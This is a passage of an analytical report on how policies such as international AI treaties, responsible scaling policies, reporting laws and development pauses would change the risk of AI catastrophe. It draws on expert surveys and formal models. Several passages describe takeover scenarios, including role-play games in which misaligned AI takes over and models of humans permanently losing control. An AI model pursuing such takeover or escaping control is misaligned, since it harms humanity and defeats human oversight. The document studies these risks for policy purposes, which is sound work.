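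The two sources shouldn't count as independent evidence that international cooperation helps most, because Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* and gave some of its estimates. In 2025, he argued that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and he stressed the role of staff and leaders at AI companies. He could argue this and also think Plan A would remove the most risk, because working toward a treaty that almost certainly won't happen may be a worse use of someone's time than persuading a company to fund a better safety team. He still considers Plan A unlikely, but now says that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile.

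### Christiano's tenfold reduction

Estimates of how much a policy would reduce risk can depend heavily on which version of it people imagine. Under a responsible scaling policy, an AI company commits to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and to pausing if its protective measures aren't good enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) estimated that a very good policy of this kind could reduce risk perhaps tenfold if companies implemented it effectively. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had helped refine the idea and was advocating for it.

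Christiano's tenfold reduction would remove 90% of the risk, compared with 63% for Lifland's move from a race to a verified slowdown. Christiano gave no baseline, so the absolute reduction is unknown. He reasoned that strong signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that companies watching for those signs would then either manage the danger or stop. He worried less about missing the signs than about whether companies would adopt good policies and act on them.

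One commenter called the tenfold claim "wild". They had taken "very good" to mean about as good as the top 5% of policies that anyone could realistically hope for, and thought such policies would lead to a pause of a few years at most. They argued that a pause that short could not make much difference if alignment was very hard.

Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to take part, and that voluntary company policies were not a substitute for it. He thought this would take significantly less political will than a global moratorium, though he called the point debatable. He still had in mind a world in which a $10 trillion industry might stay paused for years over safety. The phrase "responsible scaling policies" could easily mislead readers, because the estimate was for something much closer to *AI 2040*'s Plan A than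 to a company slowing down by itself.

Clarifying the definition narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. The commenter accepted that national and international policies can have large effects and raised their estimate of the reduction from about 1.15-fold to about 1.25-fold. This is equivalent to removing about 20% of the risk instead of 13%, still far short of 90%. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how much a thousandfold increase in safety effort, together with a pause of many years, would achieve. The commenter at first thought the extra effort would remove no more than about 5% of the risk.

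The commenter later changed this estimate to around 20%, after noticing that they had confused how much the extra effort would reduce the risk with how much difference people who worry about catastrophic risk could make by campaigning for it. A policy can be very effective even if any one group's campaign for it achieves little. The commenter had also estimated that a strong international treaty would lower the risk from about 60% to 50%, but noted in March 2026 that they no longer agreed with this estimate.

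### Policy, political will and execution

Each of these estimates combines the effects of a policy, the political will behind it, and how well governments and companies carry it out. In this invented example, a researcher separates the three.

| World | Risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| Governments are not worried and companies race | 70% |
| Governments are worried enough to want a deal, but the talks fail | 55% |
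| They sign the deal, but regulators do a poor job | 40% |
| They sign the deal and regulators do a good job | 20% |

The estimated risk is 50 points lower in the last row than in the first, but 15 of those points come from worried governments, which might fund safety research or restrain companies even without a deal. For a diplomat whose government is already worried, the estimated risk without a deal is 55%, and a deal would lower it by 15 to 35 points, depending on the regulators.

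The AI Futures Project's role-playing exercises have a similar limitation. The group has run about 100 games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In about ten, the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A before the game began, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that those games went much better on average. Because the political will was already there, the games can't show how much of the improvement came from the plan. They are also weak evidence about the chance of takeover, because the person playing the AI systems decides whether those systems are misaligned.

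In one Plan A game, governments restricted computing power but did not make research public. Researchers learned little about alignment over several years, and then a new US administration lifted the restrictions and misaligned AI took over. Something similar happened in perhaps one other game. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

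Kokotajlo thinks that if Plan A failed, the most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake, probably early on. Greenblatt is less worried about imperfect execution. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that Plan A is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" and that verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. But a mediocre version of the plan might keep very little of the benefit if approving even one dangerous system can lead to takeover.

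The version governments are most likely to accept may also lack an important part, full research transparency. Kokotajlo considers this probably the least likely element of Plan A, and some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing might be enough. Lifland's 72% is for the plan with transparency, so a deal without it would need a separate estimate.

Researchers could better isolate the effect of the deal itself by holding political will constant, as the one-vote margin does in the licensing question. They might ask experts to estimate the risk if the two governments sign a finished agreement, and again if the talks collapse at the last minute over something unrelated to AI, such as fishing rights.

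## Through which channels would policies change the risk?

Policies change the risk of catastrophe indirectly, through channels such as how fast AI improves or how much companies spend on safety. Researchers can therefore estimate a policy's effect through each channel separately. Most arguments about AI policy involve four channels: the speed of AI progress, racing between developers, misuse, and investment in safety. Speed has the best recent evidence. In 2026, the median expert on one panel put the risk by 2100 five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. But experts have rarely estimated how much a particular policy would slow AI down, and that estimate is needed to calculate the policy's effect from the fivefold difference.

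### Adding up the channels

Each channel requires two estimates: how far the policy would move it, and how much that movement would change the risk. Multiplying them gives the channel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the policy's effect:

change in risk = sum, over all channels, of (policy's effect on the channel × channel's effect on risk)

In a hypothetical example, an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and considers a law that would require developers to report very large training runs to the government. The expert describes each channel by a condition that may or may not hold in 2030.

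| Channel | Condition | Chance without the law | Chance with it | Difference the condition makes to the risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI progress is rapid | 40% | 38% | +8 points | −0.16 |
| Racing | The two leading developers are neck and neck | 60% | 65% | +4 points | +0.20 |
| Misuse | Terrorists or criminals obtain a dangerous model | 20% | 16% | +5 points | −0.20 |
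| Safety investment | Leading developers spend a tenth of their computing power on safety | 30% | 40% | −6 points | −0.60 |
| Total | | | | | −0.76 |

The expert thinks the paperwork would slow a few projects, and that officials would press developers to guard their largest models against theft. Developers who knew officials were watching would also spend more on safety. But reports might leak, and a company that learned how close its rivals were might race harder. Overall, the expert estimates that the law would lower the risk from 10% to 9.24%.

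Setting out the figures this way makes it easier to see what people disagree about. A colleague who agrees with everything else but thinks developers would ignore the officials would expect the law to reduce the risk by only 0.16 points. Another who thinks leaks would raise the chance of a close race by 30 points instead of 5 would expect the law to increase the risk by 0.24 points.

### When the channels don't add up

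The channels' effects on the risk can be added together only if each effect stays the same whatever happens in the other channels, and often it won't. These figures, also invented, give the risk of catastrophe for four combinations of speed and safety spending.

| | Low safety spending | High safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 4% | 3% |
| Rapid progress | 20% | 6% |

If AI progress is rapid and spending is low, slowing progress alone would lower the risk by 16 points, and raising spending alone would lower it by 14. Doing both would lower it by only 17 points, because either change would prevent many of the same catastrophes. Once progress is slow, extra spending removes only one more point. Adding the two separate effects would give 30 points, which is more than the whole risk. Adding separate effects can also underestimate what policies achieve together. For example, audits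 and the power to stop a release achieve little unless a government has both.

Estimating the risk for every combination of conditions avoids the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each new condition. Four channels need 16 estimates, and ten would need 1,024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it crazy to ask people for that many estimates but feasible to get them from AI forecasting models.

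Someone also has to estimate how likely each combination is, and channels tend to be correlated. A government worried enough to require reports might also fund safety research. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which they think is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Models quickly become harder to get right as they get more detailed, because four inputs have six pairs that might be correlated, while ten have 45.

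An analyst can also count the same effect twice. Suppose a law lowers the chance of rapid progress by 10 percentage points, and the risk is 8 points higher when progress is rapid. The law then lowers the risk by 0.8 points through the speed channel. Slower progress is safer partly because researchers have more time to work on safety, so that 0.8 already includes the benefit of the extra research. An analyst who enters the same research again under safety investment, as another 0.3 points, will report a fall of 1.1 points instead of 0.8. The safety row should include only the research that the law would bring about if the speed of progress stayed the same.

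### The speed of AI progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to estimate the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, both if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant (slow progress) and if it matches or surpasses the best humans (rapid progress). The last column of this table comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

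| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters of AI said the gap exists because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

It would be a mistake to conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. No law could turn certain rapid progress into certain slow progress. If a law moved 10 percentage points of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one, the medians for 2100 would imply a much smaller fall:

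10% × (10% − 2%) = 0.8 percentage points

Even this assumes that the world is as safe when a law slows AI progress as when progress would have been slow anyway. The scenarios describe how capable AI is in 2030, but not why. If progress is slow because researchers have run into technical limits, AI may stay fairly weak for decades, and the 2% may partly reflect that. A law can't create such limits, so AI slowed by one might become just as powerful a few years later.

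The panel's forecasts of cybercrime suggest that respondents treated the scenarios partly as evidence about the world they were already in. The median expert expected the losses Americans report to the FBI to be $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But the median forecasts for 2026 also differed, at $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one. The survey closed in June 2026, so a law passed in 2027 could not cause any of that $6 billion difference.

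The definition of slow progress is also disputed. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that the panel's slowest scenario already describes artificial general intelligence or something close to it. If so, the 2% is the risk from very capable AI that arrives without further surprises, and a world with much weaker AI might be safer.

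It is also unclear how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance by 2030 and slow progress 28%, but the experts were forecasting what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

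The panel's answers give little sign that slowing AI would leave humanity more exposed to other disasters, which some people hope faster AI would protect against. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If AI's 2% risk is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. Other causes then account for about 5 points in both scenarios, though this calculation mixes medians that may come from different people.

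Rapid progress might also lead to catastrophe by turning democracies authoritarian, a route outside the four channels. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. When given no scenario, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten to stay about the same.

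A newer forecast concerns a smaller difference in speed, which is closer to what most policies could achieve. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, a dashboard of risk forecasts by four frontier AI models. Each model predicted the top score, six months later, on an index that combines many AI benchmarks. If the score is at the 75th percentile of their own predictions, the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, which would raise their combined forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This figure has the same weakness as the panel's, because a high score is evidence about the technology as well as a possible cause of danger. AIRO's launch paper also presents preliminary forecasts for policy scenarios.

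### Investment in safety

The most direct estimates for safety work are old, from an August 2020 survey published in 2021. Researchers sent it to 135 specialists at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then asked for the same probability if no more work on AI safety and governance were done or funded by people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism, three overlapping movements concerned with AI risk.

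| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk as things stood | 23% | 10% |
| Risk if that work stopped | 32% | 25% |

If the same people answered both questions, the means imply that respondents expected the work to lower the risk by 9 percentage points on average, or 28% of the risk without the work. The medians differ by 15 points, or 60%, but it is possible that no respondent expected a reduction of that size.

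Respondents worked in the field, so they had reason to believe its work mattered. The question also compared all of this community's future work with none. A government deciding whether to spend another $100 million on safety research would need to know what that extra money would achieve, which could be far more or far less than what the average $100 million achieves. If a law made companies spend more on safety, the money would go to different people doing different work.

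In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that too little technical safety research would leave the future far worse than it could have been. The 44 who replied gave a mean estimate of about 30% and a median of 20%. The researcher had asked them to compare the real future with one in which humanity made an enormous research effort, such as 10,000 researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built human-level AI.

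That makes the answers roughly an upper limit. On the mean answer, technical research could lower the risk by at most about 30 percentage points, and a realistic research budget would achieve only part of that. But several respondents found it hard to imagine so much research without other changes. One said a society willing to make such an effort would probably also put far more into governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to treat this. Another thought a civilisation prepared to wait that long could avoid most of the risk from AI. Their answers therefore include some of the benefit of patience and political will, as Lifland's estimates for national plans do.

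Another respondent put the risk from too little technical research at 20%, but the risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended at 90%. This respondent considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient. On this view, research would achieve much more with other measures in place, so no single figure for the safety channel can represent its effect.

No later panel appears to have repeated either question. Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated the effect of mitigation in general, and Greenblatt's and Lifland's plans differ in time and politics as well as safety effort. In an online debate, one participant guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, would cut the risk of AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that a 90% cut couldn't be right, because different lines of research would tend to succeed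 or fail together.

### Racing and misuse

Forecasters have estimated part of a policy's effect on racing, but not how that effect would change the risk. Participants in the 2023 AI Pathways workshop expected compute limits to increase the number of leading developers, but nobody seems to have asked a panel how much more dangerous a world with twelve such developers would be than a world with four. Saeri and colleagues' panel estimated how much risk racing creates (16.6% for competitive dynamics), but this doesn't show how the risk would change if the race became somewhat closer.

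Estimates for misuse cover mostly biology, where the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about safeguards. The 2020 survey gives a rough estimate for misuse as a whole. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible causes. The median for deliberate misuse was between 10% and 12.5%, as was the median for a war made worse by AI. Three scenarios in which AI systems pursued the wrong goals together received 50%. By these figures, a policy that ended misuse would remove about a tenth of the existential risk from AI, or somewhat less if another AI catastrophe happened instead.

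Respondents had little confidence in these answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. An expert who gives misuse 70% should value controls on dangerous models about six times as highly as one who gives it 12%, even if they agree on the total risk from AI and on how well the controls work.

The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Fewer expected it to come from military systems, and fewer still from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

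The table shows how unevenly the estimates are spread.

| Channel | How far would a policy move it? | How much would that change the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Forecasts for a federal programme to accelerate AI | LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios; AIRO |
| Racing | Workshop forecasts of the number of developers | No known estimate |
| Misuse | No known estimate of how many more or fewer attackers would get dangerous AI | Epidemic forecasts under different AI capabilities |
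| Safety investment | No known estimate | The surveys from 2020 and 2021 |

Licensing has no known estimate in the first column, but for compute reporting, the workshop expected little effect on the number of leading developers. Replacing the invented entries in the table above with real forecasts would mean guessing most of them.

### Does splitting an estimate improve it?

Experiments on splitting an estimate into factors have had mixed results, and none tested the effect of a policy on a catastrophe. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected that estimating the factors and multiplying them would help mainly when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that splitting improved accuracy on nine such problems but not on six others.

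*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* is closer to the channel model because it concerns probabilities. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. In the second method, students estimated how likely the answer was if the related event was true and if it was false, and the researchers combined the figures mathematically. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire.

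Splitting a question into parts can make an estimate worse if the parts are harder to think about than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired. Students can draw on what they know to answer both parts of a general-knowledge question, but few people have experience judging how a reporting law would affect a race between AI companies.

Multiplication also compounds errors that run in the same direction, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that it is especially sensitive to them. Suppose a law would raise the chance of high safety spending by 10 points, and such spending would lower the risk by 6 points, for a true contribution of 0.6 points. An expert who overestimates both figures by half will multiply 15% by 9 and get 1.35 points, more than twice the true figure. If the expert had overestimated one figure by half and underestimated the other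 by a third, the errors would have cancelled out. But an expert who is enthusiastic about regulation in general is likely to overestimate both.

Nobody can check the results against a record of AI catastrophes, but simulated worlds offer a partial test. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times with one thing changed, then compare the effects with an AI model's forecast. At least one company already builds causal forecasts from many conditional branches, but there are no studies of how well this works. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

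Jackson and colleagues warn that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its inputs are poor. They suggest checking how much the result depends on each input. In the compute-reporting example, doubling the law's effect on speed would change the total by 0.16 points, while halving its effect on safety investment would change it by 0.30. A researcher who can investigate only one of these effects should study whether reporting would lead developers to spend more on safety.

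## Would a pause lower the risk or raise it?

A pause is most likely to lower the risk of catastrophe if all the leading developers observe it, AI is close to becoming dangerous, and researchers use the time to make it safer. It is most likely to raise the risk if a careful developer stops alone and a less careful one overtakes it. People who disagree about pausing often have different versions in mind, but some disagree even about the same version. Doubt about whether a policy lowers or raises the risk is called sign uncertainty. LEAP's experts put the risk much lower with slow AI progress than with rapid progress, but this doesn't show that a pause would lower it, because a pause can also change who leads the field and how suddenly progress resumes.

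### What people mean by a pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who starts them. A leading developer might stop alone and use its lead to take extra precautions. A government might order its own companies to stop, or several countries might agree on a ban. The first kind ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The others can last much longer, but they need enforcement and could become permanent.

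Pauses also differ in length, in how close AI is to being dangerous when they start, and in whether outsiders can check that developers have stopped. Someone can also support slowing down but oppose a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for developers to slow down and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026). A survey that asked only about a "pause" might count him as an opponent of slowing down.

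### Time to make AI safer

The main argument for pausing is that safety research takes time, and developers who move too fast may build systems they cannot control. In March 2023, 30,000 people signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of AI systems. That September, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held *AI Pause Debate Week*. The organiser wrote that many uncertainties remained.

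Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have done much with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

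The value of a pause therefore depends on how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this using the AI Futures Project's judgements. The scenario starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

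In the model, some of the risk comes from running the current AI system and builds up every month. The rest comes from each step to a more capable system. A pause stops the steps while it lasts, but the monthly risk keeps building up, so a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the total risk.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% risk corresponds to a total of 1.386. With a pause at the start, the total becomes:

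H = danger from the current system during the pause + 1.386 × share of the later danger that remains

If safety research continues at its usual level, a year's pause adds 0.018 but leaves only 35.6% of the later danger. The total falls to 0.511, a 40% risk. The other rows in this table apply the same formula to different amounts of research, assuming development then follows its original course.

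| What happens during a 12-month pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Researchers learn nothing | 76% |
| All computing power serves customers, and learning continues at half its usual rate | 57% |
| Safety research continues at its usual level | 40% |
| Computing power moves from capability research to safety research | 15% |

The 40% is an assumption. Gan chose a value for research productivity that would produce it, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate for a different policy. The table is more useful for showing how much depends on what developers do during the pause. It also shows that an early pause has little downside in this model, because the first systems are not very dangerous to run.

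Waiting adds much more risk near the end. Just before the final milestone, one more month with the current system adds about 0.6 to the total, enough to raise the risk from 75% to about 86%. Research in that month could do little to lower the risk, because Gan counts only the danger before the milestone and almost none of it is left to prevent.

Bostrom, by contrast, thinks late pauses improve safety the most. He expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. Fast progress might continue for about another year and then slow as researchers run out of easier problems.

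Much of this difference comes from their assumptions about the newest system. In Gan's scenario, it stays in use during the pause, while Bostrom is thinking mainly of a pause before wide release, when researchers can test the system under controlled conditions. A late pause in training that leaves a dangerous model on the market could therefore raise the risk, even if a late pause in releasing that model would lower it.

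### Unused computing power

Critics of pausing also worry about overhang, a build-up of computing power and better methods that developers cannot use until the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. If it kept growing at that rate through a two-year ban on training, developers would finish with 16 times as much as they had at the start. They could then train a far more capable model in one jump, and society would have no experience of the models in between. Bostrom warns that, in an extreme case, a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, beyond anyone's control.

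The size of the overhang depends on the policy. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train new models on them, and a treaty could limit chip production as well as training. The risk also depends on how the pause ends. Gan considers a developer that spends a year on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The risk in this case is 8%, even with safety research about 30% less productive than in Gan's main assumption. But customers get no service until the end of the 30 months, and the developer would have a strong reason to use all its computing power on capability research if it were free to do so.

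In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith argues against thinking of a pause as a single break after which the race resumes unchanged. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, would prefer limits that continue to apply at each new level of capability, with a way for developers to earn permission to move on. The overhang objection is weaker against such limits.

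Better algorithms are harder to contain than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match the paused leaders in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress may make a pause lasting decades unworkable.

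### Handing over the lead

A pause can also leave AI development to whoever cares least about safety. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries, one slightly more careful than the other.

| What the countries do | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| The more careful country races and builds superintelligence first | 50% |
| The more careful country holds back and its rival builds it first | 60% |
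| Neither country races | 10% |

In this example, a pause by the careful country alone raises the risk by 10 percentage points, while a pause by both lowers it by 40. An expert could give either answer without contradicting the other. If the careful country doesn't know how its rival will respond, pausing first lowers the expected risk as long as there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will follow:

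20% × 10% + 80% × 60% = 50%

Carlsmith thinks this situation may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side's best choice is to cooperate if the other will. People often compare it instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Carlsmith is right, a country that assumes its rival will race may cause the race it feared. But this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe AI is dangerous, because that government may race whatever the other does.

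A leader can pause alone for a while without losing its place. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival that starts six months behind and overtakes the leader after about 12 months of a one-sided pause. That result is mostly an assumption, because the model is fitted to a 12-month catch-up time, but it shows how limited a one-sided pause is. Bostrom considers a pause by the leader alone relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. He notes that in practice it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

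International agreements avoid the problem only if countries comply. Bostrom warns that some might move their work into covert programmes, and that national pauses might exempt the military, where there would be less public oversight. Inspections can help, but Carlsmith points out that letting development resume may require showing inspectors how the next American model works so that they can judge whether it is safe. If some of the inspectors are Chinese, the United States will assume its methods will leak, and leaks could help any secret project. The verified slowdown in *AI 2040* avoids this by making almost all AI research public, which the leading country may find hard to accept.

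Carlsmith worries most that international restraint could concentrate power. A body strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might abuse that power, and so might a single country that used its military superiority to enforce a ban. A longer delay could also help an authoritarian state catch up. An expert who defines catastrophe as AI takeover could leave these dangers out of an estimate, while one who includes permanent dictatorship would have to weigh them against the benefits of a pause.

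### Spending political support too early

An early pause might also make a later one harder to obtain. Bostrom suggests that if governments stopped AI development before it was dangerous and nothing visibly improved, people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse another when it mattered. Unheeded warnings could have a similar effect if no disaster followed. A campaign for a pause could also provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

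Supporters of public campaigning reply that more people may come to favour a pause as they become familiar with the idea, and that an unsuccessful campaign could still achieve something. Bostrom himself accepts that governments might fund more safety research as a less painful alternative to a pause. Carlsmith argues for preparing the means to restrain AI before anyone is sure they are needed, because inspections and agreements take time to set up.

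Events since 2023 give the supporters some encouragement. The open letter did not stop development, yet in September 2026 the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies joined calls for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In this case, an unheeded warning did not prevent a later one from gaining support. But AI had become far more capable in the meantime, which alone may explain the change. The letter's failure also does not show how people would react to a costly pause that governments had imposed.

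### When a pause lowers the risk but costs too much

Some opponents of a long pause accept that it would make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting always reduces the danger from AI, but people keep dying of disease and old age while they wait for superintelligence that might save them. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely. The delay that maximises their life expectancy is:

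t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. These are the results for an initial risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best delay | Risk at launch |
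|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves too little if the research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

The model counts only people already alive, which Carlsmith considers a glaring moral omission. If future generations matter too, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that chance at roughly 0.1% a year, so another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks safety research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

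In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a defender of its approach replied that the interests of existing people are worth studying separately because they may be one part of a more complex ethical view.

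Whether a pause would be harmful and whether it would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe are separate questions for anyone estimating policy effects. Someone who accepted Bostrom's basic model could think that a pause would be harmful but would not raise that risk.

### Which arguments apply to which pause

The table sets out how each version could help and how it could backfire.

| Kind of pause | How it could lower the risk | How it could raise the risk |
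|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead close to dangerous capability | Researchers can test the actual system before release | The developer overestimates its lead and a rival overtakes it |
| A careful developer stops for longer than its lead | Its staff can do safety research and share the results | Less careful developers take over the frontier |
| One country stops its own companies | Those companies no longer race one another | Work moves abroad or into exempt military programmes |
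| Countries stop for months or a few years, with inspections | Countries no longer race, and researchers gain time | Computing power builds up and the limits end all at once |
| Countries stop without inspections | The same benefits, if everyone complies | Covert programmes overtake the countries that comply |
| Countries stop for decades | Researchers gain the most time | Better algorithms defeat the limits, or enforcers abuse their power |

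A pause could come too early, when researchers have no suitable systems to study and the public sees little benefit. But an early pause would give governments more time to build institutions before they needed them.

### What is known about expert opinion

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in 2021 that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. He found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps partly because more people had joined the field. This is one person's impression of private conversations.

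Opinion at the time may also have reflected how little thought people had given to slowing down AI. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* complained that people concerned about AI usually dismissed the idea and then avoided the subject. Its author had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Researchers contacted 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. The researchers asked them how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was. A summary of the results is available from the researchers on request, but readers must follow a policy on sharing it further.

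The questions limit what the survey could show about a pause. A respondent might oppose funding a goal because it would raise the risk, because it was unlikely to succeed, or because other work needed the money more. Only the first reason is about whether the goal would raise or lower the risk. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release, and a member of the Rethink Priorities team later said readers might notice some odd omissions.

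More recent surveys don't always ask about the effects of policies. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, conducted in February 2026, reports answers from 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The survey asked which kinds of work should get more resources, but not how a pause would change the risk. One respondent wanted a slowdown or pause to have its own category and would have given it many more resources.

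The 2023 adversarial collaboration came closer to answering this question by asking about an enforced six-month international pause. But most participants seem to have treated the pause as a sign of a more cooperative world, so someone who feared that the pause itself would backfire could still have given a lower estimate of the risk in a world where it happened.

### How a median can hide the disagreement

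Suppose a better survey asks 100 experts about one clearly described pause. All of them put the risk at 20% without it. With it, 60 expect the risk to fall to 12% and 40 expect it to rise to 26%. The median change is a fall of 8 percentage points, because more than half the experts gave that answer. The mean change is much smaller:

60% × (−8) + 40% × (+6) = −2.4 points

A newspaper could accurately report either figure without readers learning that 40% of the experts expected the pause to make a catastrophe more likely. Either figure could also come from a panel whose members all agreed.

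| What the 100 experts expect | Median change | Mean change | Share expecting a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 expect 12% and 40 expect 26% | −8 points | −2.4 points | 40% |
| All expect 12% | −8 points | −8 points | 0% |
| All expect 17.6% | −2.4 points | −2.4 points | 0% |

The median can also change sharply when a panel splits this way. If 11 of the 60 optimists changed sides, the median would go from an 8-point fall in risk to a 6-point rise, while the mean would move only from −2.4 to about −0.9.

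Researchers should therefore report how many experts expect the risk to fall, stay the same or rise, along with the average change each group expects. The nuclear policy study did part of this for its six policies. A legislator who sees that 40% of a panel expects a pause to raise the risk can ask why. If those experts fear that other countries would cheat, adding inspections might change their minds. If they then expected the risk to fall to 16% instead of rising to 26%, the panel's mean reduction would grow from 2.4 percentage points to 6.4.

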